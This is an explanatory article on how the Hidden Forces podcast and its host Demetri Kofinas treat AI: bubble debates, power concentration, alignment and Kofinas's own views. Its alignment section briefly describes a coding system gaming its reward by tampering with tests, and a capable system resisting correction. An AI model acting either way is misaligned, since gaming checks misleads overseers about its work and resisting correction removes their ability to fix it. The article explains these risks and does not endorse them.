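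Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist, told Kofinas that the giant cloud companies paying for the data centres are in a stronger position than their counterparts were in the internet boom. He thought chips and electricity had become the main limits on growth. Kedrosky and Armstrong may disagree less than they seem to, because a profitable company can survive a bad investment even when its lenders, suppliers and shareholders lose heavily. All these guests were arguing about what AI is worth, so the boom they described is closer to an ordinary bubble than to the financial nihilism Kofinas saw in cryptocurrencies.

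By the end of November the question had become more pressing, because share prices had fallen after the AI company Anthropic went public. Kofinas and Chase Taylor, an investment researcher, discussed whether forced selling by hedge funds and a flood of new shares explained the fall better than anything to do with AI. If so, the fall is poor evidence that AI companies were overvalued. The episode also returned to the subject of chips. Its notes present as fact that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, helped undermine US export controls on China, and include the questions of why and at whose direction.

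### Alignment and loss of control

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is difficult because developers train a system on what they can measure. For example, a programming system rewarded when its code passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. The worry about loss of control is that a very capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction.

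The risk that AI is misaligned is separate from the risk that it concentrates wealth and power. A perfectly aligned system does what its owners want, so it could make a few owners far more powerful, while a badly aligned one could do enormous damage even if millions of people held shares in it. Antitrust law and taxes can spread power and money around, but they do not make a system's behaviour more reliable. Hao's work touches on both problems, and her case for smaller systems is partly about safety. She told Marx that developers of a system with a narrow, well-defined purpose can anticipate how it might fail and fix the faults before releasing it.

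Hidden Forces often covers the concentration of power but seldom AI alignment. The clearest exception is a 2024 episode with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to bring the control problem to a general audience. In March 2026, Kofinas interviewed Sebastian Mallaby about Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, and what can be learned from Hassabis's story about the "existential stakes" of AI.

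Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security who later worked on security strategy at Google, came closest to combining the two risks. In May 2026 he told Kofinas that AI threatens civilisation and that the institutions meant to protect people have failed to grasp this. He feared both that AI may prove uncontrollable and that it would give individuals the destructive power of a state. Most of the conversation seems to have been about the second fear, and it extended to terrorism, domestic unrest and the power of a few AI magnates. Better alignment with the user would not stop a terrorist from designing a weapon with AI, because the system would already be obeying the terrorist. Taylor ended with some optimism, pointing out that humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons.

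The word "alignment" does not appear in this sense in the notes on Taylor, Manidis, Burn-Murdoch, Kedrosky or Armstrong, though the subject may still have come up on air. Kedrosky, for example, discussed how AI risks multiply and why he expects serious regulation only after a major failure.

Military AI gets even less attention. Schmidt's book covers it at length, but the notes for eight 2026 episodes on the US-Iran war do not mention AI, even though one of the episodes is about the future of warfare. Cyberattacks come closer to being a regular subject, since Chase Taylor and Kofinas discussed AI's threat to power grids and water systems in November.

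This pattern probably reflects Kofinas's interests more than a judgement that alignment is unimportant. He tends to book economists, investors, historians and former officials, who know a lot about jobs and power, but few of them study how AI systems learn their goals.

### Kofinas in his own voice

Little of what Kofinas thinks about AI is public. His most substantial statement is a monologue he wrote in 2017 about digital technology, machine intelligence and people's sense of agency. He replayed it in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, as the Hidden Forces episode *Machine Intelligence, Humanity, & the Will to Power*. According to the episode notes, he still believed, as he had in 2017, that advances in technology and science were strongly shaping culture and politics, and the monologue was even more relevant than when he wrote it.

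According to the same notes, "nothing short of our humanity is at stake". They list total war, the security state, surveillance capitalism, and apathy and nihilism as threats, but not machines that escape human control. The term "surveillance capitalism" is Zuboff's, and the worry about apathy resembles Kofinas's idea of financial nihilism. In 2022 he evidently worried more that people would surrender their judgement to technology and its owners than that the technology would pursue aims of its own.

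By June 2024, Kofinas was appearing as a guest to discuss artificial intelligence. *Demetri Kofinas of Hidden Forces Podcast on AI and Hyperbaric Chambers* (2024), from the Colorado radio station KOA, announced his appearance there and recommended paying for the second half of his interviews, but did not give his opinions.

In October 2026, Kofinas and Jim Bianco, who runs a market research firm, discussed how AI agents were already changing their own businesses, which Hidden Forces described as financial research and continuing education. AI can now cheaply produce transcripts and written analysis like those Kofinas sells, but the Genius community's dinners are harder to replace.
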